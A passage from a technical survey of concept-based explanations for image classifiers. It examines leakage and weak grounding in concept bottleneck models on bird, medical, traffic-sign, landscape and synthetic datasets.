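A patch-based model can be checked exactly, because each score comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often this patch was within about 34 pixels of the keypoint for the correct body part. They counted only cases where the part was visible and the model had correctly found the concept.

| Part that the concept describes | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
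|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model focused mostly on the head, even for concepts about other parts. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines all 112 labels. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a randomly chosen point would fall inside it about 7% of the time. The model did worse than that for tails and legs.

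The comparison between the two columns is the strongest evidence against the class-level labels, because the network and the list of concepts are the same in both. Image-level labels more than double the success rate for bodies and nearly double it for wings, but tails and legs remain near or below chance. These parts are small and often at the edge of the bird, and the patches lie on a fairly coarse grid.

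Blurring parts of the photographs gave similar results. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept describes, the patch-based model's score fell by 0.44 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring a random area had much less effect. The drop was much larger for the head (0.76) than for the other parts (0.14).

In the CEM, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it nearly as much. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user looking at the concept scores would see almost no change and could not tell why the prediction had changed.

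This also affects corrections, one of the main reasons for building a bottleneck model. If the score for "notched tail" really reflects the head, the second stage has learned to use it as evidence from the head. A user who looks at the tail and changes the score then gives the second stage a different kind of information from what it was trained on. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections.

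### CBM-Bench and two datasets with part masks

CUB marks each bird part with only a point, and results from CUB alone may reflect that dataset's peculiarities. *CBM-Bench*, published by Alshami and colleagues in November 2026, therefore adds two datasets with masks for parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. PartImageNet covers animals, vehicles and bottles. Pascal-Part photographs often show several objects, so Alshami and colleagues kept only photographs with a single annotated object, to avoid confusing the parts of different objects.

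They tested six bottleneck models. Three are "hard" models, which pass on a yes or no for each concept, and three are "soft" models, which pass on graded values or vectors.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Concepts | Class accuracy, hard models | Class accuracy, soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 | 200 | 112 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 24,067 | 158 | 40 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
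| Pascal-Part, single object | 4,737 | 20 | 89 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet shows leakage most clearly, meaning class information in the concept representations beyond what the named concepts express. Its 40 concepts are coarse parts, such as "quadruped head" and "fish tail", from only 11 kinds of thing. They can distinguish a dog from a fish but not one kind of dog from another. A classifier given the true concepts identified only about 12% of the classes correctly. The soft models reach 71% or more, so most of their accuracy must come from something other than the named parts.

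All six models have a concept accuracy of 98% or 99% on PartImageNet, but always answering "no" would be about 92% accurate, because on average a concept is present in fewer than 8% of the training images.

Alshami and colleagues also measured leakage directly, by comparing how much the predicted concept and the true label reveal about the class. For concept *i*, the measure is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(ĉᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

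Here ĉᵢ is the prediction, *c*ᵢ is the true label and *y* is the class. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another, and *H*(*y*) is the amount of information needed to identify the class. The hard models showed almost no leakage on any of the datasets.

On CUB, this result follows almost automatically from the labels. The species determines every class-level label, so each label already carries as much information about the species as a yes-or-no value with its base rate can. A yes-or-no prediction with a similar base rate cannot carry more, so a hard model would score close to zero even if it obtained every concept by recognising the species. This may explain how hard models can match the ordinary network on CUB and fail on PartImageNet, whose part labels do not identify the class.

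### How much of the evidence lies inside the mask

Alshami and colleagues tested grounding with attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a concept prediction. They calculated the share of positive contributions that fell inside the concept's mask. With Grad-CAM, a widely used method, the six models scored 26% to 40% on CUB, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part.

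These scores depend heavily on mask size. If the contributions were spread evenly over the image, the score would equal the share of the image that the mask covers. Based on the average mask sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for each concept, that share is about 7% for PartImageNet and 5% for Pascal-Part. The models do somewhat better than an even spread on PartImageNet and hardly better on Pascal-Part. For CUB, the list gives the sizes of whole birds rather than parts. If the scores also used whole-bird masks, they measure how much of the evidence lies on the bird, but not whether it lies on the right part.

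The scores also depend on the attribution method. With the variant Guided Grad-CAM, the scores on CUB rise to between 53% and 68%. A third method ranks the six models in an order unrelated to the rankings from the other two. The tests therefore support the general finding that grounding is weak on small parts, but they cannot show which model is best grounded on CUB. Alshami and colleagues also tested the CUB models on SUB, a set of generated bird images described in a later section.

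### Worker error and the 37.5% figure

For a concept that is always visible and never varies within a species, the class-level label is better than the original labels because the vote corrects workers' mistakes, as Koh and colleagues intended. Suppose every bird of a species has a yellow breast, the breast is visible in all 60 photographs, and workers notice it 80% of the time. About 12 of the original labels will be wrong, and the vote will correct all of them.

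One of Saralajew and colleagues' results fits this argument. They trained models on the workers' labels and tested them on new photographs. The CEM and the ordinary bottleneck model agreed with the workers' labels about 80% of the time and with the class-level labels about 84%. This could be because the models had learned the real attributes and could not predict the workers' random mistakes, but models that had learned to recognise the species would also agree more with the class-level labels.

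The certainty scores also do not establish whether careless labels are the main problem. Saralajew and colleagues argue that agreement would have risen by more than two points if they were, but a worker can be certain and wrong. Independent relabelling would help separate mistakes from real differences between photographs, and researchers have done this for 11 of CUB's attributes.

A model that takes its information from the right places could also score above 37.5%, which Saralajew and colleagues describe as the centre of a "reference band". The workers' answers contain mistakes, and a yes or no leaves out details that a model can legitimately use, such as how much of the breast is yellow. The classifiers had only about 24 training photographs per species, and more photographs or more careful labels might raise the figure considerably. An accuracy of 70% is therefore a reason to check where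 a model's information comes from, but showing that it comes from the wrong places requires the tests on patches and hidden parts.

### Is leakage always harmful?

If the concepts cannot identify the class, a bottleneck model can be accurate only by using other information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is normal outside benchmarks, because nobody can list and label every concept a task needs. A model without such leakage would then be too inaccurate to use.

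On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part of the representation that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. This term measures the model's error in predicting the class after all the named concepts are set to their labelled values. The model then has to learn to use the corrected concepts and to keep any extra information where corrections do not erase it.

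The main test uses a version of CUB, often called CUB-Incomplete, with 22 of the 112 concepts. One model passes the 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled values to its second stage. The other passes on only the 22 scores, and its second stage learns from the labelled concepts.

| | With 500 unlabelled values | With 22 concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

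The leaky model is far more accurate than the other model and predicts the concepts about as well. It also responds to corrections, and with several concepts corrected, it is more accurate than the other model with all 22 corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, although the leaky model had 522 inputs. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

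This is good evidence that leakage need not stop a model from responding to corrections. It is weaker evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest, because all of these tests use class-level labels, and a model can reach a high concept AUC by recognising the species. The corrections are also unrealistic. They come from the profile of the correct species and include parts that the photograph does not show, so each one partly reveals the species. A birdwatcher could correct only what is visible, and those corrections would be closer to the workers' labels, which identify the species much less reliably.

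Whether the full set of 112 concepts is complete depends on how the photographs are labelled as well as on which concepts are in the list. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the set complete because each species has its own profile, while Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete because the workers' answers identify only 37.5% of the birds. Both are right about the labels they use, which differ even though the list of concepts is the same.

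Saralajew and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga disagree less about leakage itself. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be useful, but want to know where the extra information comes from before crediting the concepts for a model's accuracy. On the worry about interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage explains no more, since it has the same 22 concepts and is less accurate. That is a fair defence as long as users know that the explanation is partial, because about 26 percentage points of accuracy in the CUB test depend on unnamed values.

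### Unobserved parts and training on regions

In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) allow a third label besides yes and no, "unobserved", and leave these cases out of both training and testing. For CUB, they return to the workers' labels for all 312 attributes. They mark an attribute as unobserved if cropping the photograph has removed the relevant part, so the model is not penalised for missing a tail that was cropped out.

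This covers only some of the hidden parts, since a tail can also be behind a branch. CUB's certainty scores could help, because the lowest score means the worker could not observe the attribute. When training on image-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues gave answers with that score a tenth of the normal weight. Neither approach helps with the vote's other problem, that males and females of the same species can look different.

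Yan and colleagues also draw a square around each part's keypoint and train the model to find its evidence for a concept inside the relevant square. Of the 312 attributes, 278 refer to a part with a location. To test grounding, they count a prediction as a hit if a 90-by-90-pixel window around the strongest evidence contains the keypoint. Twelve earlier models had hit rates of 22% to 56% on CUB, and the new model reached 98%. Without training on these squares, it scored 18%, about what a randomly placed window would get, since the window covers 16% of the image.

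The improvement barely affected species accuracy, which was 86% with or without the regions. The regions changed which parts of the image the model used, but they did not help it predict the workers' answers about concepts. Mean average precision for concepts was about 32% in both cases.

A hit rate of 98% is less conclusive than it looks, because the training squares and the test use the same kind of keypoint. The underlying network also mixes information between patches, so evidence that appears to be on the tail may come from elsewhere in the image. Yan and colleagues recognise this, and train the model so that hiding the right part lowers a concept's score more than hiding another part does. Across six datasets, hiding the right part lowered the score by 0.2 to 3.3 standard deviations on average, compared with at most 0.21 for other parts. The smallest effect of hiding the right part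 was therefore no larger than the largest effect of hiding another part.

The method needs few labelled regions. The hit rate was still about 85% when only 200 of CUB's training photographs had concept labels and regions and the rest had just species labels.

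## Expert-labelled datasets in medicine, traffic and ecology, 2018 to 2026

The workers who labelled CUB didn't need to know about birds to see a yellow breast, but specialist images are harder to label. Most people would overlook a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel of the retina that looks like a red dot, and grassland that a farmer will plough up next year can look the same as permanent pasture. The general datasets also lack the concepts that specialists use. Broden, for example, has labels for knobs and headboards but not for bone spurs. The labels for specialist images therefore have to come from someone with training or from an authoritative document.

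| Dataset | Labelled images | Source of the concept labels | Form of label | Rarest concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 36,369 | one radiologist per X-ray for eight concepts, two for the other two | severity grade for the whole image | in more than 5% of training images |
| Breast ultrasound (BUS-BRA) | 1,875 | one radiologist | yes or no for each lesion | not reported |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB-Concepts) | 11,180 | hand labelling, based on a treaty's definitions | yes or no for each image | "120", in 146 of 8,600 training images |
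| Drone landscapes | 653 | the images themselves, hand-made maps and official registers | one concept per image | ponds and minor cereals, 20 images each |

### Retinal signs that nobody else can test

In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms and the scars of laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores, and an unrelated sign had a low one. For grade 1, a sign abbreviated as HMA also scored high, although it is more typical of grade 2. This was consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted wanted the network to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

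Schwalbe notes that the concept data are not freely available, so other researchers cannot repeat the analysis. Kim and colleagues also do not state how many images they used for each sign or who labelled them. Another group could label its own retinal photographs, but if its scores differed, it could not tell whether the network or the example images caused the difference. Even for everyday objects, the vectors that Ramaswamy and colleagues trained on ADE20k were almost perpendicular to those they trained on Pascal for the same concepts.

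The grade 1 result is uncertain because eyes with more advanced disease usually have microaneurysms too, so the HMA vector may partly represent microaneurysms, which do belong to grade 1. Resolving this requires suitable images, and training a vector with microaneurysm-only images as negatives would help to separate the two signs. Laser scars are a different problem. Doctors use laser treatment for advanced disease, so a network that relies on the scars gets part of its answer from an earlier diagnosis.

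### Knee X-rays

The knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. Each of the 36,369 observations is one knee at one of five visits. The observations come from 4,172 people, almost nine per person, so the dataset has far fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Koh and colleagues kept each person's X-rays in the same part of the data, so that no one appears in both training and testing.

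Schwalbe's survey gives the number of concepts as ten in one place and 18 in another. Koh and colleagues started with 18 and kept ten: bone spurs and hardened bone at four places each, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. They dropped the other eight, such as cysts, which were each absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. Each remaining concept appears in more than 1,000 of them. Including the rare concepts had made the model worse at predicting the overall severity of the arthritis.

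Two radiologists graded the overall severity and the joint space on each X-ray. A third settled certain disagreements, and for the rest the more senior reader's grade was used. A single radiologist graded the bone spurs and hardened bone. Koh and colleagues describe these rules but don't report how often the readers agreed. The overall grade is partly subjective. According to *ClinNet* (2026), which proposes a network for grading knee X-rays, earlier studies consistently found notable disagreement between readers, and between repeated readings by the same person, especially in the early stages of disease.

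Many of the concept grades were filled in by default. The Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed signs other than joint space narrowing only in people who reached arthritis grade 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, in at least one knee at some visit. Following an earlier analysis, Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs can therefore mean that a radiologist saw none or that nobody checked for them. Grade 1 means doubtful signs of arthritis, so some of these zeros may hide faint spurs. The concepts could no longer distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

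The zeros also affect which concepts look rare. If half of the X-rays came from people who were never assessed, a sign found in 8% of the assessed X-rays would have a base rate of 4%, and the 95% rule would remove it.

More importantly, whether a person has real concept grades or zeros in their place depends on the severity that the model has to predict, so a model that recognises a healthy-looking knee can predict eight zeros without examining any of the eight places. When Koh and colleagues corrected two predicted concepts by replacing them with their labels, the typical error in the severity grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on the merged scale of 0 to 3. Some of that gain may come from this dependence, because a bone spur grade above zero reveals that the person reached grade 2 at some point.

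Still, the expert labels helped. With about a quarter of the training data, a bottleneck model graded knee X-rays about as accurately as a standard network trained on all of it. With CUB's bird concepts, bottleneck models had at most a slight advantage, and only on small training sets. One likely reason is that radiologists use the knee concepts to decide the grade, whereas a bird's species doesn't depend on how people describe it. The bottleneck model needs fewer X-rays, but this doesn't save radiologists' time, because each X-ray needs eleven grades (ten concepts and the overall severity) instead of one. Fully grading a quarter of the X-rays therefore takes 2.75 times as many grades as giving every X-ray a single grade.

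### Skin lesions and blood cells

Derm7pt is a skin dataset covering about 1,000 lesions. Its concepts come from a checklist that dermatologists use to score seven features of a lesion. Nicolson and colleagues looked for signs of melanoma in this dataset.

SkinCon, released in 2022, has a much larger vocabulary. It contains 3,230 photographs of skin disease labelled with 48 clinical terms, such as "plaque" and "erosion", but only 22 of these terms apply to at least 50 photographs. Even with no photographs set aside for testing, the other 26 terms have fewer positive examples than Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used to train each of their probes. Some researchers have instead used generated images, such as those in SCDB, which imitate skin lesion classification with geometric shapes.

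The vocabulary for blood cells is small enough to label every image fully. WBCAtt, from 2023, contains about 10,300 microscope images of single white blood cells, each labelled with 11 attributes, such as the shape of the nucleus and the colour of the granules. A cell has few parts and fills most of its image, which leaves less background that a probe could detect instead of the concept than in a photograph of a bird on a branch. The attributes can still occur together, because each type of white blood cell has a typical appearance.

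### Breast ultrasound with one labeller

BUS-BRA is a public collection of 1,875 breast ultrasound images from 1,064 patients. For *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist marked whether each of 15 concepts was present in each lesion. The concepts come from BI-RADS, the system that radiologists use to describe breast images and rate the risk of cancer. Five describe the lesion's edge, such as "circumscribed" (sharply bounded) and "spiculated" (with spikes radiating from it). BUS-BRA also has masks, which outline the whole lesion rather than the individual concepts.

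A biopsy confirmed whether each lesion was cancer, but no such test exists for an "indistinct" edge. Expert judgement can differ from the biopsy. In the comparison that Harmanani and colleagues report for BUS-BRA, radiologists identified 93.9% of the cancers but also suspected cancer in about 24% of the benign lesions. Harmanani and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between observers makes medical concept labels noisy, but only one radiologist labelled these concepts, so nobody can measure how noisy the labels are. They also do not report how many lesions show each concept, so a user cannot tell from the paper which concepts have too few examples.

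Researchers tried to enrich the labels by having a vision-language model write a report on each image. Given only the image, the model wrote fluent reports that were often wrong, and adding the BI-RADS guideline improved mainly their structure and style. The researchers therefore also gave it the radiologist's concept labels, and a radiologist checked the resulting reports. The reports add context but still depend on the original labels.

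Concepts taken from a guideline are familiar to doctors, but the list can be incomplete. In the guideline text that Harmanani and colleagues give their system, a lesion that is taller than it is wide is a warning sign. Orientation is not among the 15 concepts, however, so no probe trained on these labels can show whether a network uses orientation. Harmanani and colleagues also note that a radiologist's risk rating may reflect subtle cues or intuition even when each listed feature looks benign.

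In one of their comparisons, a network based on CLIP had an AUC of 93.5% when it predicted cancer directly and 91.8% when it had to predict the 15 concepts first. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the concepts miss. On CUB, the same change reduced species accuracy from 85.7% to 67.0%. The BI-RADS terms may therefore cover most of the useful evidence in an ultrasound image. But graded concept scores can leak information about the diagnosis, and separating benign from malignant lesions takes much less information than separating 200 species. Repeating the test with yes-or-no concepts would show how much of the 91.8% depends on leakage.

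### Traffic signs and their legal definitions

A radiologist has to judge whether an edge is indistinct, but a treaty defines what a stop sign looks like. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains more than 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. To describe them, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues translated the relevant passages of the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals into logical statements. The statement for one kind of stop sign is

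octagonal shape ∧ red ground ∧ white "stop" symbol ≡ stop sign

Every such stop sign has these three properties, and any sign with all three is a stop sign. Bird species can't be defined this way, because a cardinal with unusual feathers is still a cardinal.

One could use definitions like these to label the whole dataset by copying each sign's properties to all its photographs. For GTSRB-Concepts, released in 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead labelled 41 concepts by hand in 200 training and 60 test photographs of each kind of sign. Readers can use their counts to check how accurate copied labels would have been.

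Labels copied from each sign's class to its photographs would have been nearly perfect for shapes. All 200 training photographs of stop signs show an octagon, and 196 have the "stop" symbol. Copied labels would have been less reliable for numbers. The symbol "120" is present in only 146 training photographs, although the dataset includes 200 of the 120 km/h sign. This is probably because some GTSRB photographs are only 15 pixels wide, too few to read three digits. Copying "120" to all 200 would have made at least 54 (27%) of the positive labels wrong, but the labels for this concept would have been more than 99% accurate over all 8,600 training photographs.

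Labels copied from the sign definitions would also miss things outside the sign. The hand labels record 8,773 shapes in the 8,600 training photographs, probably because some photographs show part of a second sign. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also added a label for the pole that holds the sign up, which is not part of the definitions and is visible in about 40% of the photographs.

Even perfect labels do not show which property a network has learned. In GTSRB, the only octagonal signs are stop signs, so a probe for "octagon" can succeed by detecting the word "stop" or the whole sign. A-GTSRB, an enlarged version from 2019, could help. Schwalbe reports that it includes generated signs with new combinations of shape and colour, patches pasted into the backgrounds, and labels for colours, shapes, letters and symbols. If a probe for "octagon" also works on octagons in unfamiliar colours, it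 probably does not depend on the usual red. However, such signs do not appear on real roads, and a network trained on real signs may respond to them in unusual ways.

Traffic signs are also an easy test for probes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that a linear model could predict the concepts directly from the pixels with 84% accuracy on GTSRB, compared with 63% on CUB and 59% on the ImageNet attributes. The GTSRB photographs are close-ups taken almost from the front, so a red border is usually in about the same place. A probe with 84% accuracy on traffic signs is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about them.

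### Landscapes from drone images

Ecologists train networks to predict where a species lives, and want to know which features of the landscape the predictions depend on. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) provides 653 image patches for this purpose, taken from drone flights over five sites in France. They show 15 concepts, such as hedgerows, wetlands and maize fields. Each patch covers a square about 41 metres wide, centred on the concept, and combines five bands of light, including near-infrared, with two maps of height. The dataset also includes 1,450 random patches from the same flights as negative examples.

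The networks under study were trained on the same drone images, so the probe dataset matches the training data, as Ramaswamy and colleagues advise. No existing collection could have matched it, because ordinary photographs lack the infrared and height data.

Choosing the concepts required ecological expertise, and labelling them often required data beyond the images. Trees hide many streams and ponds, so de la Brosse and colleagues used hand-made maps of the water at each site. They identified crops and grassland from the French agricultural land register, and organic fields from the national organic farming agency's register. For hedgerows and woods, they examined the images and used the height data to confirm that the vegetation was more than 2.5 metres tall.

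These sources may be more reliable than an ecologist's guess, but they can assign a concept that the image does not show, as CUB's class-level labels do when they mark a hidden tail as notched. A probe for "stream" trained on patches where trees cover the water may learn to detect a line of trees.

De la Brosse and colleagues used the patches to study networks that predict the presence of stoneflies and caddisflies, based on catches from 234 sticky traps. For stoneflies, woodland ranked above most other features. Isolated trees, wetlands and permanent grassland also counted towards presence in all three networks, while buildings and crops counted against it. This agrees with what ecologists know about the insects' sensitivity to farming. The basic TCAV score for woodland differed in one network, but the ranking used a different network. The basic scores were too coarse to rank the concepts.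 In one network, 13 of the 15 concepts scored either 0.90 or 0.10, so the team compared the concepts in pairs instead.

The results for water are harder to believe. Both insects spend their early lives in fresh water, yet ponds counted against the presence of stoneflies in all three networks, with scores between 0.10 and 0.16. De la Brosse and colleagues suggest that the laser used to measure height works poorly on water and that trees block the camera's view. The small sample may also matter, since the dataset has only 20 pond patches, which may share features unrelated to water.

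Organic and conventional crops had almost the same scores in every network. De la Brosse and colleagues suggest that damage to the wider landscape may cancel out the benefits of a single organic field. A simpler explanation is that both vectors mostly represent farmland, because both sets of patches show fields and the random patches often do not. When the researchers compared the concepts in pairs, organic crops ranked above conventional ones for both insects. This could reflect farming methods or other differences between the 30 organic and 50 conventional patches, such as the crops growing there.

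## Generated images with known concepts, 2017 to 2026

Photographs contain only the combinations of concepts that occur in the world. In the drone landscapes, for example, organic crops never appear without farmland. A program that generates images can combine any two concepts or keep them apart, and it can record exactly what each image contains.

Generated images have exact labels. Researchers can also choose how often each concept appears and how often any two concepts appear together. For example, a concept found in 0.5% of photographs can appear in half of the generated images. The drawback is that generated images are usually simpler than photographs.

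| Dataset | Released | What an image shows | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 2017 | one flat shape | shape, size, rotation, position |
| 3dshapes | 2018 | one solid object in a room | shape, size, viewing angle, three colours |
| BAM | 2019 | an object pasted into a photograph | object, scene |
| SCDB | 2020 | geometric shapes that imitate a skin lesion | ten concepts |
| XTRAINS | 2020 | a simplified train | features of the train, with boxes |
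| Elements | 2024 | several small shapes | seven properties of each shape |
| Playing cards | 2024 | three cards | which cards they are |
| SUB | 2025 | a realistic bird with one unusual attribute | the new attribute and the one it replaces |
| PseudoKitchens | 2026 | a realistic kitchen | visible ingredients and their outlines |
| Robots and Sudoku | 2026 | a cartoon robot or a filled-in puzzle | body parts, or which rows, columns and blocks are valid |

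### Every combination of factors

dSprites has one image for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions, 737,280 in total. 3dshapes combines 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 viewing angles and 10 colours each for the object, the wall and the floor, which gives 480,000 images. In a complete set like this, no factor reveals another. Cubes are red exactly as often as spheres are, so a probe for "cube" cannot succeed by detecting red. A researcher who wants a correlation can create one by deleting images, such as all the red spheres.

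Nicolson and colleagues created Elements partly because datasets with one object per image don't require a network to match properties to objects. Each image in Elements contains several elements, each with its own colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position. An image of a striped square and a plain triangle, for example, contains stripes and a triangle but no striped triangle. Generating an image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older program that renders solid objects in three dimensions.

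BAM, also known as BIM, pastes objects into photographs of scenes, such as a dog into a bedroom. Researchers can train one network on these images to name the object and another to name the scene, and an explanation of the scene network should give the dog little weight. BAM's concepts are more complex than coloured shapes, but Nicolson and colleagues point out that real images make it hard to establish how a network should use each concept. The bedroom photograph, for example, also contains lamps and rugs that BAM does not label.

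### From picture to concepts to class

SCDB and XTRAINS also have rules that determine an image's class from its concepts. In SCDB, the rule combines small geometric shapes that stand for signs of skin disease. XTRAINS comes with an ontology, a set of logical definitions of train types based on their visible features. A researcher who knows the rule can compare an explanation of the network with the actual reason for the label.

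In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) generated images of Three Card Poker hands. The concepts are the 52 playing cards, and the class is the type of hand, which the rules of the game determine from the cards.

Suppose an image shows the three of hearts, the four of clubs and the five of diamonds. The concept labels are "yes" for these three cards and "no" for the other 49. The ranks are consecutive but the suits don't all match, so the class is "straight" rather than "straight flush". Replacing the five of diamonds with the nine of diamonds changes two concept labels and changes the class to "high card", which is for hands without a combination.

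Furby and colleagues made three versions of the dataset, each with 10,000 images. In the first, a program draws the cards at random, so "high card" has 5,191 training images and "straight flush" only 20. The next version makes all six classes equally common, which means that the same few straight flushes appear again and again. The last allows only one hand per class and uses 11 cards:

| Class | The only hand in that class |
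|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥ 3♥ 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣ 4♦ 4♠ |
| Straight | 3♥ 4♣ 5♦ |
| Flush | 4♦ 6♦ 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣ 5♦ 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠ 5♦ 10♥ |

Like CUB, this version has class-level labels, but every card labelled as present is visible. Researchers can therefore use it to study the effect of repeated combinations when all the labels are correct.

### Two concepts that always appear together

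In the one-hand-per-class version, the two and the four of hearts never appear apart. Suppose one detector for "two of hearts" really looks for the two, and another looks for the four:

| Cards in the image | Training images | Correct label for "two of hearts" | Detector that looks for the two | Detector that looks for the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 500 | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither | 500 | no | no | no |
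| Only the two | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Only the four | 0 | no | no | yes |

Both detectors are 100% accurate on the training images and on test images made in the same way. Collecting more images this way does not help, because they all belong in the top two rows. On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of image, the detector that looks for the four would be 50% accurate.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, measured this effect with scenes drawn by CLEVR. Each scene contains two to four objects, and the concepts are six shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Size, colour and material vary at random. For each of the 15 possible pairs of shapes, they generated a dataset in which the two always appeared together, trained networks to detect all six shapes, and tested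 them on images without that correlation. These are some of the results:

| Pair that always appeared together | Accuracy for the first shape | Accuracy for the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

The networks learned the torus and apparently used it to answer questions about the icosphere. The score of 43.1% supports this. If an image contains two, three or four different shapes with equal probability, any two given shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of images. A network that answers questions about the icosphere by checking for the torus would therefore be right about 44% of the time. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the torus is easier to learn because its shape is distinctive. For pairs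 without such a clear difference, the networks partially learned both shapes.

Accuracy also fell for shapes that varied freely. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 77%. Heidemann and colleagues suspected that cubes and cylinders share visual features, and that the network no longer learned these properly. When they trained a separate network for each shape, accuracy for the cylinder rose to 98%. Accuracy for the cube was still 44%, because separate networks learn from the same ambiguous images.

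Partial correlations did less harm. With the full training set, accuracy for the icosphere fell only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9. If each shape appears in half of the images, a correlation of 0.9 means that 5% of them show one shape without the other, or 500 out of 10,000. A fifth of the data contains only 100 such images, which fits the finding that accuracy falls at lower correlations when the training set is smaller.

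### Detecting and reducing the problem

An ordinary test set has the same correlations as the training set, so a model that relies on them can still score well. Heidemann and colleagues propose measuring accuracy separately on images with both or neither of two concepts and on images with only one. They also remove a concept from the image and check whether the prediction changes. Both tests detected the icosphere detector in a case where ordinary test accuracy looked fine.

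In CUB, Heidemann and colleagues found 119 pairs of concepts with a correlation above 0.6, such as yellow underparts and a yellow belly. As expected, accuracy for strongly correlated pairs was lower on images labelled with only one of the two. For traffic signs, they used 43 concepts copied from the sign classes, which make 903 pairs, but only 18 of these pairs had enough images of each kind for the comparison. Many real datasets may therefore have too few images to test for this problem or solve it.

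One remedy is to give images that show only one of the two shapes more weight in training. With a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%, and accuracy for the cube in a similar test from 75.6% to 83.2%. It cannot help when the correlation is 1, because no images then show only one of the shapes.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts CAVs after training, making those of correlated concepts more nearly perpendicular while keeping each one pointed towards its own concept. On CelebA and FunnyBirds, a set of generated bird images, the adjusted vectors were better than ordinary CAVs at adding or removing one concept without affecting the others. Here too, if two concepts always appear together, the images don't show which of two perpendicular directions belongs to which concept.

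Correlations between concepts can also be useful. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that correcting concepts improved accuracy more when the concepts were more strongly correlated. If a model has learned that certain colours go with certain numbers, correcting the colour also gives it information about the number. But this helps only if the same correlation holds in the data people use the model on.

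### Which card the evidence comes from

Furby and colleagues trained bottleneck models on all three versions of the card dataset, and concept accuracy was above 99.9% in each. They then traced predictions back through the network to the pixels and measured how much of the positive evidence for a card lay on that card rather than on the other two.

For the random hands and the hands with balanced classes, the share was mostly between 70% and 80%. In an ordinary network trained without concept labels, it was between 30% and 40%, about as expected if the evidence were spread evenly over three cards. With one hand per class, most cards had a low share, even though the model identified them almost perfectly.

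The exceptions fit the explanation. The four of clubs and the four of spades had high shares, and each appears in two hands alongside different cards. The five of clubs also had a high share, but the models used its pixels to detect the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts too. The five of clubs appears only in the pair, so a model that detects it can infer the rest of the hand.

Repeated combinations can therefore cause poor grounding even when the labels are correct. CUB has both problems, so correcting its labels for hidden tails would still leave parts that usually appear together. The results also show that a standard bottleneck model can use the right evidence if the combinations vary enough. However, cards are an easy case because they are separate objects with clear symbols, while a bird's tail is a small part of a larger object.

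Furby and colleagues repeated the comparison with CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The concepts were 13 findings, such as fractures and an enlarged heart. For the restricted versions, they kept only the most common combination of three, four or five findings. Models trained on these versions used nearly the same area of the X-ray for every finding, whereas models trained on the full dataset used different areas for different findings.

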